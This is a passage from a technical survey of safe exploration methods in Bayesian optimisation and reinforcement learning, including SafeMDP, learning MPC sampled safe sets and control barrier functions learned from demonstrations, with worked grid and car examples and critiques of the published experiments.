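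These comparisons measure the best performance found and include little about how often a trial broke the coverage constraint. Violations are a concern because CoSBO computes its correlation from performance, not safety, and correlation ignores differences in level. If one antenna's coverage is always 0.5 higher than another's, their correlation is exactly 1, but an algorithm that treated the first antenna's data as the second's would overestimate every safety margin by 0.5. The simulations also rescaled each function using its true minimum and maximum, which an operator would have to estimate. The SafeOpt-MC theorem covers a run with borrowed data only if the confidence intervals remain valid for the new antenna.

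### When an old log expires

Even data from the same system can become misleading as parts wear out and conditions change. SafeOpt never removes a seed from its safe set, so it would keep treating a logged setting as safe after it had become unsafe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with TVSafeOpt, an algorithm whose model treats time as an additional input, so older measurements count for less.

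The algorithm also needs a limit $L(t)$ on how much the safety function can change at any input between time $t$ and $t+1$. With one constraint, the safe set at step $k$ follows SafeOpt's rule with this limit subtracted:

$$S_k = \{x' : \ell_k(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') - L(t) \ge 0 \text{ for some } x \in S_{k-1}\},$$

where $L_x$ is the Lipschitz constant for the inputs. Unlike SafeOpt's safe set, this one can shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

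The drift limit determines how long a log can certify safety. If the safety function in the one-dimensional example can change by up to 0.1 per month, then after four months a logged value of 1 guarantees only 0.6. The certified set around the two points shrinks to $[0.4,1.6]$ and $[8.4,9.6]$, just as it did when the readings were uncertain by 0.4. After ten months only the points themselves are certified, and after that nothing is. A label gives no margin, so it stops certifying its point as soon as the system can change at all. An online learner can renew its margins by testing the points again while they are still known to be safe, but an offline learner has to deploy before the margins run out.

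TVSafeOpt's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every input in the safe set is safe at every time step. The theorem requires valid norm and Lipschitz bounds, a limit on drift, and a seed that is safe with some margin at the start. TVSafeOpt guarantees near-optimal performance only while the problem is not changing.

In a synthetic test, the safe region was a circle that moved back and forth, and the single seed was outside it at time steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still classified the seed as safe, whereas TVSafeOpt treated it as possibly unsafe. The researchers then simulated three gas compressors with changing demand and gradual wear. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and cumulative regret was 74.9% higher. Some unsafe settings remained despite the theorem, possibly because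 the true Lipschitz constants are hard to obtain and the researchers describe a practical version of the algorithm that doesn't use them.

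## Safe sets of states and the need for a way back

A team tuning a drone can land it after each test flight and try any other certified pair of gains. A robot that learns while moving has less freedom, because each action determines the state from which it must choose the next one. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that SafeOpt can test any certified input regardless of what it tested before, whereas a moving robot can use a certified state only if it can get there and leave again without entering an unsafe one.

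A state can also meet the constraint but leave no safe way to continue, as when the car in the earlier braking example is too close to the obstacle to stop in time. A safe set of states must therefore exclude these states.

### The three tests in SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to systems with a finite number of states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, which must be at least $h$ for the state to be safe. The learner takes noisy measurements of this value, and a Gaussian process turns them into a confidence interval with lower bound $\ell_t(s)$. Transitions are deterministic, and the learner knows them in advance. In this section, $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$.

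Let $\hat{S}_{t-1}$ be the safe set after the previous round. A state enters the new set only if it passes three tests.

The first is SafeOpt's test. Some state already in the safe set must have a large enough margin to cover the distance to the new one:

$$S_t = \{s : \ell_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \text{ for some } s' \in \hat{S}_{t-1}\}$$

The second test asks whether the learner can get there in one step from the safe set:

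$$R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) = \hat{S}_{t-1} \cup \{f(s',a) : s' \in \hat{S}_{t-1},\; a \text{ available in } s'\}$$

The third asks whether the learner can get back. For any set $X$, the states that can return to it in one step are

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, X) = X \cup \{s \in S_t : f(s,a) \in X \text{ for some } a\}.$$

SafeMDP starts with $X = \hat{S}_{t-1}$ and applies this operator repeatedly until the set stops growing. The result, $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1})$, contains every state with a return route of any length, as long as the whole route passes the first test. The new safe set is the intersection:

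$$\hat{S}_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1})$$

The learner then picks the most uncertain expander in $\hat{S}_t$, moves there along the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts the next round.

### A grid with a one-way drop

Suppose a small robot explores six cells on two levels.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper level | A | B | C |
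| Lower level | D | E | F |

The robot can stand still or move between neighbouring cells on the same level. A ramp connects A and D in both directions, and a wall separates B from E. The robot can roll down the ledge from C to F but cannot climb back up. The threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 1 per cell, and the distance between two cells is the number of rows plus the number of columns separating them. The seed is B. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume exact measurements and use no Gaussian process.

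The robot measures a value of 1.2 at B. This certifies all the cells at distance 1, which are A, C and E. A and C also pass the other two tests, so the safe set becomes A, B and C. E fails the second test because of the wall.

Next the robot measures 1.2 at C. F is at distance 1, so its value is at least 0.2 and it passes the first test. It also passes the second, because the robot can roll down from C. But the only way back from F runs through E, D and the ramp. D is two cells from B and three from C, too far for either measurement to show that it is safe. F therefore fails the third test, and the robot stays on the upper level.

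If the robot measures 1.2 at A, D passes the first test, the route F–E–D–A is complete, and F joins the safe set without any new measurement near it. If the robot measures only 0.5 at A, the value at D could be as low as −0.5. D then stays uncertified, and the robot never enters E or F, although both are safe.

Without the third test, the robot would have rolled down to F after its second measurement. If D were unsafe, the robot could then only stand still or move between E and F forever. It would never break the constraint, but it would learn nothing more about the upper level. A vehicle that can't stand still may not have safe states to keep moving between, in which case it would eventually have to enter an unsafe one.

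### The theorem, and a rover on Mars

If the learner knew $g$ to within $\epsilon$ at every state in its safe set, it could apply the three tests repeatedly until the set stopped growing. This final set is the reachable safe set for this problem, $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$. In the grid, $\bar{R}_0$ contains all six cells when the value measured at A is 1.2, but only A, B and C when that value is 0.5 and D is unsafe.

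Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the learner visits is safe, including those it passes through on the way to a measurement. With the same probability, there is a round $t_0 \le t^*$ after which

$$\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat{S}_{t_0} \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0), \qquad \text{where } t^* \text{ is the smallest integer with } \frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

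As in SafeOpt's theorem, $\beta_t$ is the squared width factor, $\gamma_t$ is the information term and $C$ depends on the noise. The bound is on the number of measurements, and the robot may take many steps between measurements. The theorem covers only exploration, since SafeMDP has no reward to maximise.

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using height data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with one state per square metre. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25 degrees. Safety in this task depends on the action as well as the state, because a rover can roll down some slopes that it can't climb. SafeMDP handles this by adding an extra state for each action and giving that state the action's safety value. The map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

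SafeMDP ran for 525 rounds, explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Without the return test, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. With the return test but no safety test, the map showed a way back from everywhere, so the rover crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

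This test used only one map, and the theorem does not cover it because the researchers fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which aims at safety in each round instead of over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration at this resolution. A real rover's kernel would have to be tuned on other terrain.

### Random transitions and faster estimates

SafeMDP needs to know exactly where each action leads, but wheels slip on sand. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow each action to have several possible outcomes with known probabilities, and change two of the tests:

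- To pass the return test, a state needs an action with some chance of progress towards the safe set and no chance of leaving the group of states that pass. The algorithm removes states that fail and repeats the check until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the robot can return with probability 1, though it may need several attempts.
- To pass the arrival test, a state needs an action that may lead to it and whose other possible outcomes all pass the return test too.

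Suppose a move from B to C in the grid has a 10% chance of carrying the robot over the ledge to F. As long as F has no certified way back, the robot is not allowed to attempt the move, so it can't reach C. A small chance of slipping can therefore prevent the robot from reaching states that are themselves safe and returnable.

For continuous states with normally distributed errors, Shinde and colleagues drop the return test because tracking complicated sets becomes too hard. A normal distribution has no bounds, so no action could meet a requirement of certainty anyway. Their continuous version is still designed to keep the robot in safe states, but it no longer guarantees that the robot can finish its task.

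Murali and colleagues keep the known, deterministic transitions but replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates the safety value of a state by a weighted average of all measurements within a distance $\lambda$. Adding a measurement takes the same time however many came before. If the $N$ measurements in range have equal weight, the estimate is within

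$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)}$$

of the true value for all states and times together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $\sigma$ describes the noise. The formula needs a Lipschitz constant but no RKHS norm bound.

The first term doesn't shrink with more data, because the true values of neighbouring states may differ. With Murali and colleagues' settings for a 40-by-40 map of Mars, the error bound is 0.35 after one measurement, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it cannot fall below 0.08. Completely flat ground had a margin of 0.55 in that test, so the bound leaves plenty of room there but little on steep slopes.

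In its second phase, CoLSAFE-MDP maximises reward within the certified set. In the Mars test, it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation. SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and violated the constraint once. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states against 674 for SNO-MDP. The map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of cells, and the claim of nearly three times as many safe states is hard to interpret. The researchers reused the Lipschitz constant from a randomly generated grid, so the theorem covers the Mars run only if that constant also holds for the real terrain.

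### A region of attraction as the safe set

A drone or a robot arm has continuous states, and its designers rarely know exactly how it will respond to an action. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) handle such systems by building the safe set around a controller that brings the system back to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. A system that starts in the controller's *region of attraction* stays in that region and eventually reaches the target, so every state in the region has a way back.

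Checking this directly would mean following every path for ever. A *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$ reduces the check to a single step. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good candidate. Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows action $u$ in state $x$, and let $\pi$ be the controller. If

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ with } v(x) \le c,$$

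then the set $\mathcal{V}(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\}$ is a region of attraction. The system can't leave the set because $v$ would have to rise.

The learner has an approximate model of $f$ from physics and learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process. Because it doesn't know $f$ exactly, it requires $v$ to fall even in the worst case consistent with the data.

A one-dimensional example shows how the region grows. Let $v(x) = x^2$, so that $v$ falls whenever the system moves closer to 0. Suppose the model predicts that the controller halves $x$ at each step, with an error of at most $0.25x^2$. The next state is then at most $0.5|x| + 0.25x^2$ from 0, which is less than $|x|$ as long as $0 < |x| < 2$. If new data halve the error bound to $0.125x^2$, the same calculation certifies the same controller for $|x| < 4$, a region twice as wide.

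Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, had kept the controller fixed in this way, so its true region of attraction limited how far the safe set could grow. The 2017 method also changes the controller. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner adjusts the controller for better performance, with a penalty if $v$ might not fall.
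2. It finds the largest $c_n$ for which the worst-case test holds throughout $\mathcal{V}(c_n)$.
3. It lists the pairs of a state and an action from which the next state is certain, under the model, to stay inside $\mathcal{V}(c_n)$.
4. It drives the system to the most uncertain of these pairs, tries the action and updates the model. The current controller serves as a backup.

The learner can try actions that its controller would never choose, because the controller can recover from the result. If a controller update shrinks the region, the learner can go back to the previous controller.

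Berkenkamp and colleagues prove three guarantees for an idealised version of the algorithm, which hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$. First, the estimated region always lies inside the current controller's true region of attraction. Second, no experiment takes the system out of that true region. Third, after a finite number of measurements, the learner has explored at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same seed and knows the effect of each safe action on $v$ to within $\epsilon$. The practical version does not have the third guarantee.

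### The pendulum test and its limits

The researchers tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The learner's initial model had too small a mass and no friction, so the first controller worked only near the upright position. The researchers then used a small neural network as the controller. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell, and control was much better than at the start.

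As in the drone flights, the researchers used a fixed width factor of 2. They say this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states together. This is weaker than the theorem's guarantee, because the region is safe only if the test is right everywhere inside it. In a simulation they could compare the estimate with the true region, which a team with a real machine could not do.

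The method has two practical limits. The first comes from checking the Lyapunov condition on a grid. The learner tests a finite number of states and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps, so at each grid point it requires

$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

Here $u_n$ is the highest value that $v$ might take after the step, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its grid point, and $L_{\Delta v}$ combines the Lipschitz constants of $v$, the dynamics and the controller. A finer grid makes the test easier to pass but takes more computation. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by four for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and by 4,096 for a drone with twelve. Close to the target, $v$ is almost zero and can't fall by the required amount on any grid, so the designers have to trust the first controller there.

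The second limit is that the learner may be unable to reach the chosen states. The analysis assumes that it can reach any state in the region, but a controller that always heads for the target passes through only some of them. Wendl and colleagues say the method relies on a manual reset at each time step. Resets take no effort in a simulation, but *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) notes that on real systems they usually take considerable resources or manual work, and may be feasible only near the original starting states.

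Model predictive control can avoid both the grid and the resets. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) requires the system to have a feasible path back to a known safe region at every time step, with high probability. The learner needs to check one return path at a time instead of a whole region. According to Wendl and colleagues, though, such methods don't guarantee that the final policy is close to optimal.

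### What the seed must contain

In Bayesian optimisation, one point known to be safe is enough of a seed because each trial starts afresh. In sequential decision-making, each action affects the next state, so the seed must be a set of states together with a policy that keeps the system in that set.

| Work | Dynamics | Measurement noise | Smoothness | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | Known and deterministic; finitely many states | Bounded | Norm bound and Lipschitz constant for the safety function | Safe states with a path between any two of them inside the seed |
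| Shinde and colleagues, discrete version | Known probabilities; finitely many states | Bounded, for the intervals taken from SafeMDP | Norm bound, which implies a Lipschitz constant | A set in which some action always keeps the robot |
| Murali and colleagues | Known and deterministic; finitely many states | No heavier tails than a normal distribution | Lipschitz constant for safety and reward | Safe states |
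| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Deterministic, with an approximate model known | No heavier tails than a normal distribution; state fully observed | Lipschitz dynamics and controller; norm bound on the model's errors | A controller and a small region that it stabilises, plus a Lyapunov function |

A single state can meet SafeMDP's requirement if the robot can stay there, as a parked rover can. An aeroplane in flight has to keep moving, so a single state is not enough. Its seed could be a circular holding pattern and the controller that flies it. Murali and colleagues ask only that the seed states be safe, but if there is more than one, their algorithm also needs a safe path between them.

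A recording can supply such a seed, depending on where the run went. Suppose a person once drove the robot in the grid from B through C, F, E, D and A back to B, and the log marks every cell as safe. All six cells form a valid seed, even if the log contains no safety margins, because the run links them in a loop. If the recording ends at F, only B and C qualify, because the log shows that F is safe but not that the robot can get back from it.

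## Learning a safe set of states from recorded trajectories

If a recorded run loops through safe states, it shows a safe way to continue from every state it visits. In 2016 Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli used this idea to build a control method called *learning model predictive control* (LMPC). It suits tasks that a robot repeats many times, such as laps of a race track. The basic method has a strong guarantee, but the guarantee applies only to a deterministic system with an exactly known model. Later methods drop these conditions but lose parts of the guarantee.

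### The sampled safe set

Suppose that $j$ earlier runs all met the constraints and reached a goal where the robot can stay. Run $i$ visited the states $x^i_0, \dots, x^i_{T_i}$. The *sampled safe set* contains every state from every run:

$$\mathcal{SS}^j = \bigcup_{i=1}^{j} \{x^i_0, x^i_1, \dots, x^i_{T_i}\}$$

From any state in this set, the robot can repeat the action recorded in the log for that state. In a deterministic system, that action leads to the next recorded state, and so on to the goal. Each state therefore has a safe continuation, so the learner doesn't need to test separately whether the robot can return to safety.

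LMPC uses the set as the place where every plan must end. At each time step, the controller plans $N$ actions by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} w(x_k,u_k) + Q^j(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \quad x_N \in \mathcal{SS}^j,$$

with all states and actions inside their limits. Here $w$ is the cost of a step in time or energy, not harm, and $Q^j(x_N)$ is the lowest cost at which any recorded run got from $x_N$ to the goal. The controller carries out the first action and then plans again.

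For example, suppose a robot moves along a straight track with a goal at position 4 and a wall at position 5. Its state is (position, speed). In each step, the position increases by the current speed, and the robot may change its speed by −1, 0 or 1. The log contains one slow run, and the controller plans two steps ahead.

| Step | Recorded run | Next run with LMPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
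| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | (4, 0) |
| 5 | (4, 0) | |

The new run saves a step by passing through (1, 2), a state that isn't in the log. The controller accepts this state because it can brake from there to (3, 1), which is in the log. If the robot kept its speed at (1, 2), it would reach (3, 2). Position 3 is clear of the wall, but the next position would be 5 whatever the robot did. The condition on the end of the plan therefore rules out keeping speed at (1, 2).

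The safety proof is by induction. If the controller has a valid plan at one time step, it can carry out the first action, keep the rest, and add the action recorded at the plan's final state. The result is a valid plan for the next time step, so a controller that starts with a valid plan always has one. The same argument shows that the total cost can't rise from one run to the next. Each completed run is then added to the safe set, which can only grow.

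### Where noise and unknown dynamics break the proof

Suppose random bumps change the robot's speed by up to 0.1 per step. If the robot brakes at (3, 1) as recorded, it may arrive at (4, 0.1) instead of (4, 0). The sampled safe set doesn't contain (4, 0.1), and the log has no action for it. If the change in speed can take any value in that range, the robot will almost never land exactly on a recorded state.

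Unknown dynamics cause a different failure. Without noise, the robot can still replay the old run safely, because replaying needs no model. To improve on that run, it has to predict what happens at (1, 2), where it has never been. If braking at speed 2 reduces its speed by only 0.5, the robot arrives at (3, 1.5). Even if the brakes work fully from then on, it reaches position 4.5 at speed 0.5 and then hits the wall.

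In a linear system with convex limits, the learner can fill the space between recorded states. The state halfway between (1, 1) and (1, 2) is (1, 1.5). If the robot applies the average of the two recorded actions there, it moves to (2.5, 1), which is halfway between the two recorded successors. All such mixtures together form a solid region instead of scattered points, so a state away from the region's edge can be disturbed slightly and remain inside. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) reports that Rosolia and his colleagues also obtained guarantees for linear systems with random disturbances. Mixing fails if an obstacle is in the middle, because the average of a path to its left and a path to its right can run through it.

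### A density or a classifier in place of the exact set

Robots that see through a camera and have no accurate model need an approximate safe set. SAVED (Thananjeyan et al., 2019) fits a probability density to the states of successful runs and requires each plan to end where the density is high enough. LS3 (Wilcox et al., 2021) compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and trains a neural network to classify each list as inside or outside the safe set. Both methods learn the dynamics from data and simulate possible futures to avoid plans with a high estimated chance of constraint violation.

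A high density at a state means that successful runs passed nearby, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe action exists from that exact state. In the track example, (3, 1.5) is close to the recorded state (3, 1), but a robot at (3, 1.5) can't avoid the wall. An estimated safe set that included (3, 1.5) would allow a plan that ends in a crash.

The learner also needs examples of violations, because a classifier trained only on safe states could call every state safe. Quessy and colleagues therefore list two kinds of recording that this approach needs: runs that reach the goal and runs that deliberately break the constraint. SAVED and LS3 used hand-written controllers to produce their demonstrations. A drone team would have to crash real drones, crash simulated ones, or already have enough accidents in its logs.

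### How a learned safe set can shrink to nothing

Quessy and colleagues tested how many demonstrations are enough by running a method based on LS3 on three simulated navigation tasks, with 64-by-64-pixel images as input. In SimplePointBot, the robot steers around a block by choosing its velocity. SimpleVelocityBot is similar, but the robot chooses its acceleration, which makes control harder. In Bottleneck, the robot passes through a pipe between two chambers without touching the walls. The reward is −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal.

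The robot never learned to reach the goal with fewer than 125 demonstrations in SimplePointBot or fewer than 50 in Bottleneck. In SimpleVelocityBot, no number of demonstrations led to a reliable policy. These are failures to complete the task, not safety violations, and a robot that never leaves its starting point may well be safe.

The failures came from a feedback loop. A policy trained on few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal. Its failed episodes are added to the training data, which shrinks the safe set and value function at the next update. A smaller safe set permits fewer plans, so the robot succeeds even less often. In SimplePointBot, the safe set had almost vanished after 50 updates, and the robot stayed where it was because it predicted that every move would be unsafe. The exact LMPC set can't shrink like this, because a later failure never removes a recorded state.

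As a remedy, Quessy and colleagues propose *optimistic forgetting*. Every 25 episodes, the method checks the returns, scaled to be comparable, and deletes those episodes from the training data if the returns are below 0.5. With this method, the robot learned SimplePointBot from as few as 25 demonstrations, and with 125 it also learned to reach the goal in SimpleVelocityBot.

This trade-off is risky for a real robot because an episode that ends in a collision also has a poor return, so the rule can delete the robot's own evidence of which situations are dangerous. The curves showing the improvement plot return rather than violations, so we can't tell from them whether forgetting made collisions more common. The method also assumes that the original data include some successful runs.

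Quessy and colleagues also tried to replace hand-written controllers with unsupervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises varied behaviour without a task reward. This method easily produced plenty of data, but it was hard to get a useful balance between runs that reach the goal, even clumsily, and runs that break the constraint.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* defines a safe set by an inequality instead of a list of states. It is a smooth function $h(x)$ of the state, and the safe set is $\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. For a system with dynamics $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state and $u$ the action, some permitted action must satisfy

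$$\langle \nabla h(x),\, f(x) + g(x)u \rangle \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is increasing and zero at zero, for instance $\alpha(h) = h$. The inequality allows $h$ to fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. A system that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ and always uses actions that satisfy the inequality therefore stays in $\mathcal{C}$.

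In the earlier example, a car approaches an obstacle and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, its spare distance is $h = d - v^2/10$. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, $h$ is 10. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the inequality requires the car to slow by at least 2.5 metres per second every second. At 40 metres and the same speed, $h$ is 0 and the car must brake fully. The distance $d$ alone would not be a valid barrier function, because a car one metre from the obstacle can be going too fast to stop in time.

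Engineers use a barrier function as a *safety filter*. Another controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. A suitable $h$ is hard to find because few systems are as simple as this car.

### Learning a barrier from expert demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn $h$ from recorded pairs of a safe state $x_i$ and the expert's action $u_i$. They assume the dynamics are known exactly. They place a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each recorded state, and the union of these balls is the region $\mathcal{D}$ that the data cover. They then add a thin layer around $\mathcal{D}$ and sample points from it by computer. The method labels these points unsafe to keep the learned set inside $\mathcal{D}$, although many of them may be safe.

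The algorithm looks for the simplest $h$ that satisfies three inequalities:

$$h(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{at recorded states well inside } \mathcal{D}$$

$$h(x_i) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{at the sampled points in the layer}$$

$$\langle \nabla h(x_i),\, f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i \rangle + \alpha(h(x_i)) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} \quad \text{at every recorded pair}$$

In the last one, the expert's action serves as proof that a suitable action exists. The three constants $\gamma$ are margins, and they let the algorithm extend each inequality from the data points to the space between them. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance, and the left side of the last inequality by at most $L_q$. If every state in $\mathcal{D}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of a recorded state, and every state in the layer lies within $\bar{\epsilon}$ of a sampled point, it is enough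 that

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}}{L_h}, \qquad \bar{\epsilon} < \frac{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h}, \qquad \epsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}}}{L_q}.$$

Robey and colleagues prove that $h$ is then a valid barrier function on $\mathcal{D}$, and that its safe set is nonempty and lies inside the true one. The result holds with certainty, not only with high probability.

SafeOpt needed a Lipschitz constant for an unknown safety function. Here the constants are for a learned function and known dynamics, so a team can check them after training. Simple function classes have formulas for these constants, but calculating them exactly for deep neural networks is intractable in general. The only general method for the constants of a network's gradients is to sample many points, which can miss the worst one.

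The proof also requires $\mathcal{D}$ to lie inside the truly safe region. If a recorded state is close to an obstacle, the user has to shrink $\epsilon$ or leave that state out. This requires knowing the state's distance from the obstacle, which a log that only labels states "safe" doesn't include.

The first test shows how cautious the result can be. A point moves in a plane and is safe when both coordinates are at most 1. The demonstrations follow rings around the origin, with an $\epsilon$ of about 0.017. $h$ must rise from −0.3 at the layer to 0.1 at the nearest ring that has to count as safe, a distance of about 0.17, so its average slope must be 2.4. The density conditions allow slopes of up to 6 near the recorded points on those rings. Sparser data would lower this limit, so $h$ would have to rise more gently, leaving less room for the safe set.

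The learned set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. It covers about 8% of the square between −1 and 1, although the whole square is safe. The set excludes the middle of the ring, even though a point there would have to cross the ring to reach danger. Robey and colleagues describe an extension that counts enclosed regions like this as safe. In simulation, the filter also drew the point back to the ring when it started well outside $\mathcal{D}$, but the theorem doesn't cover these starts.

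The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does with SafeOpt's grid. Another of the paper's tests, in which two aircraft avoid each other, has six state variables. Expert demonstrations help because they cover only a small part of the space, but the certified set is then confined to that part.

### Model errors and the edge of the data

Exact dynamics are rare outside simulation. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allow an approximate model $\hat{F} + \hat{G}u$ with known error bounds $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_G$. The barrier condition becomes

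$$\langle \nabla h(x),\, \hat{F} + \hat{G}u \rangle + \alpha(h(x)) \ge \|\nabla h(x)\|\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|).$$

The right side is the largest amount by which model errors could worsen the rate of change of $h$. If the system estimates its state from camera images, another term allows for errors in that estimate. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar construction for systems whose state can jump, such as a walking robot when its foot strikes the ground.

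Sampling a layer around the data is hard when the data form a complicated shape. Lindemann and colleagues instead relabel the states at the edge of the recorded data as unsafe. For each recorded state, their algorithm lists the 200 nearest other states. States at the edge appear on fewer of these lists than states in the middle, so the algorithm labels any state that appears on too few lists as unsafe.

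They applied this to lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, using demonstrations of a conventional controller making a left turn. They set the threshold so that it labelled 40% of the safe points unsafe, although each of these states was safe when the controller visited it.

The count depends on the density of the data as well as on where the edge is. A rare manoeuvre, such as a sharp correction after a drift, may leave so few points that the algorithm labels it unsafe. Yet the method most needs recoveries, because the barrier condition is easiest to meet where the expert moves away from danger. The layer must also surround the data without gaps, and edge points alone may not be enough for this. Lindemann and colleagues check the conditions after training and accept the result if the conditions hold "satisfactorily", since meeting all of them may be impossible in practice, but the theorem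 no longer applies if any of them fail.

### Learning a filter without known dynamics

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a barrier function from offline data without a model of the dynamics. Their data must include more than demonstrations, because the method needs a safety margin $\ell(x)$ for every recorded state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The barrier $B$ then follows from a recursion:

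$$B(x_t) = \min\{\ell(x_t),\, \max_u B(x_{t+1})\}$$

$B$ is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. Suppose a recorded run has margins of 5, 3, 1 and 2. Computed backwards from the end, $B$ is 2 at the last state and 1 at the three before it. If the run ends with a margin of −1 instead, $B$ is −1 at every state, unless another action would have led to a higher minimum margin.

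That "unless" is the difficult part, because a log contains only the actions that somebody took. Tayal and colleagues train a neural network using *expectile regression*, a lopsided error measure. With $\tau$ set to 0.9, underestimates count nine times as heavily as overestimates. This moves the estimate towards the best outcomes in the data without requiring a guess about the result of any untried action. But in a noisy system, some of those outcomes come from luck. When the researchers raised $\tau$ to 0.99, the cost in a simulated hopping task rose from 0 to 0.27.

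In the main test, a vehicle with a fixed forward speed had to steer past a circular obstacle. The data came from random steering, and a policy that imitated it avoided a collision in only 49% of episodes. The researchers added filters to this policy and compared them with FISOR, a method that learns a whole policy offline. They also ran a boat task in which a current pushes the boat towards obstacles.

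| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Safe episodes, boat |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a barrier in the style of Robey and colleagues | 92.48% | 88.43% |
| FISOR | 95.78% | 85.78% |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.28% | 97.56% |

The paper states that its main experiments used a $\tau$ of 0.9, but its comparison of settings gives 98.28% for 0.99 and 97.72% for 0.9. The ranking is the same either way. V-OCBF also had the fewest violations in five simulated tasks with a speed limit. These results are not evidence against the theorem of Robey and colleagues, because their method used a learned model of the dynamics here, while the theorem requires an exact one.

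V-OCBF also needs a learned dynamics model during deployment, because the filter has to predict how each action would change $B$. The share of safe vehicle episodes rose to 99.52% when the filter used the true dynamics instead. The share fell to 94.64% when the researchers used the learned model both in the filter and to train the barrier, probably because the model had to predict the effects of actions that the data didn't contain.

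The paper proves that the system stays in the safe set from one step to the next if the barrier and its rate of change are exact. A trained network meets neither condition, and Tayal and colleagues state that their barrier "is not a formally verified certificate". Their filter may also relax the safety inequality, at a penalty, when no permitted action satisfies it. They report that this hardly ever mattered in their tests. Still, only 98.28% of episodes were safe, so about one in 58 had a collision, which is far too many for a real vehicle.

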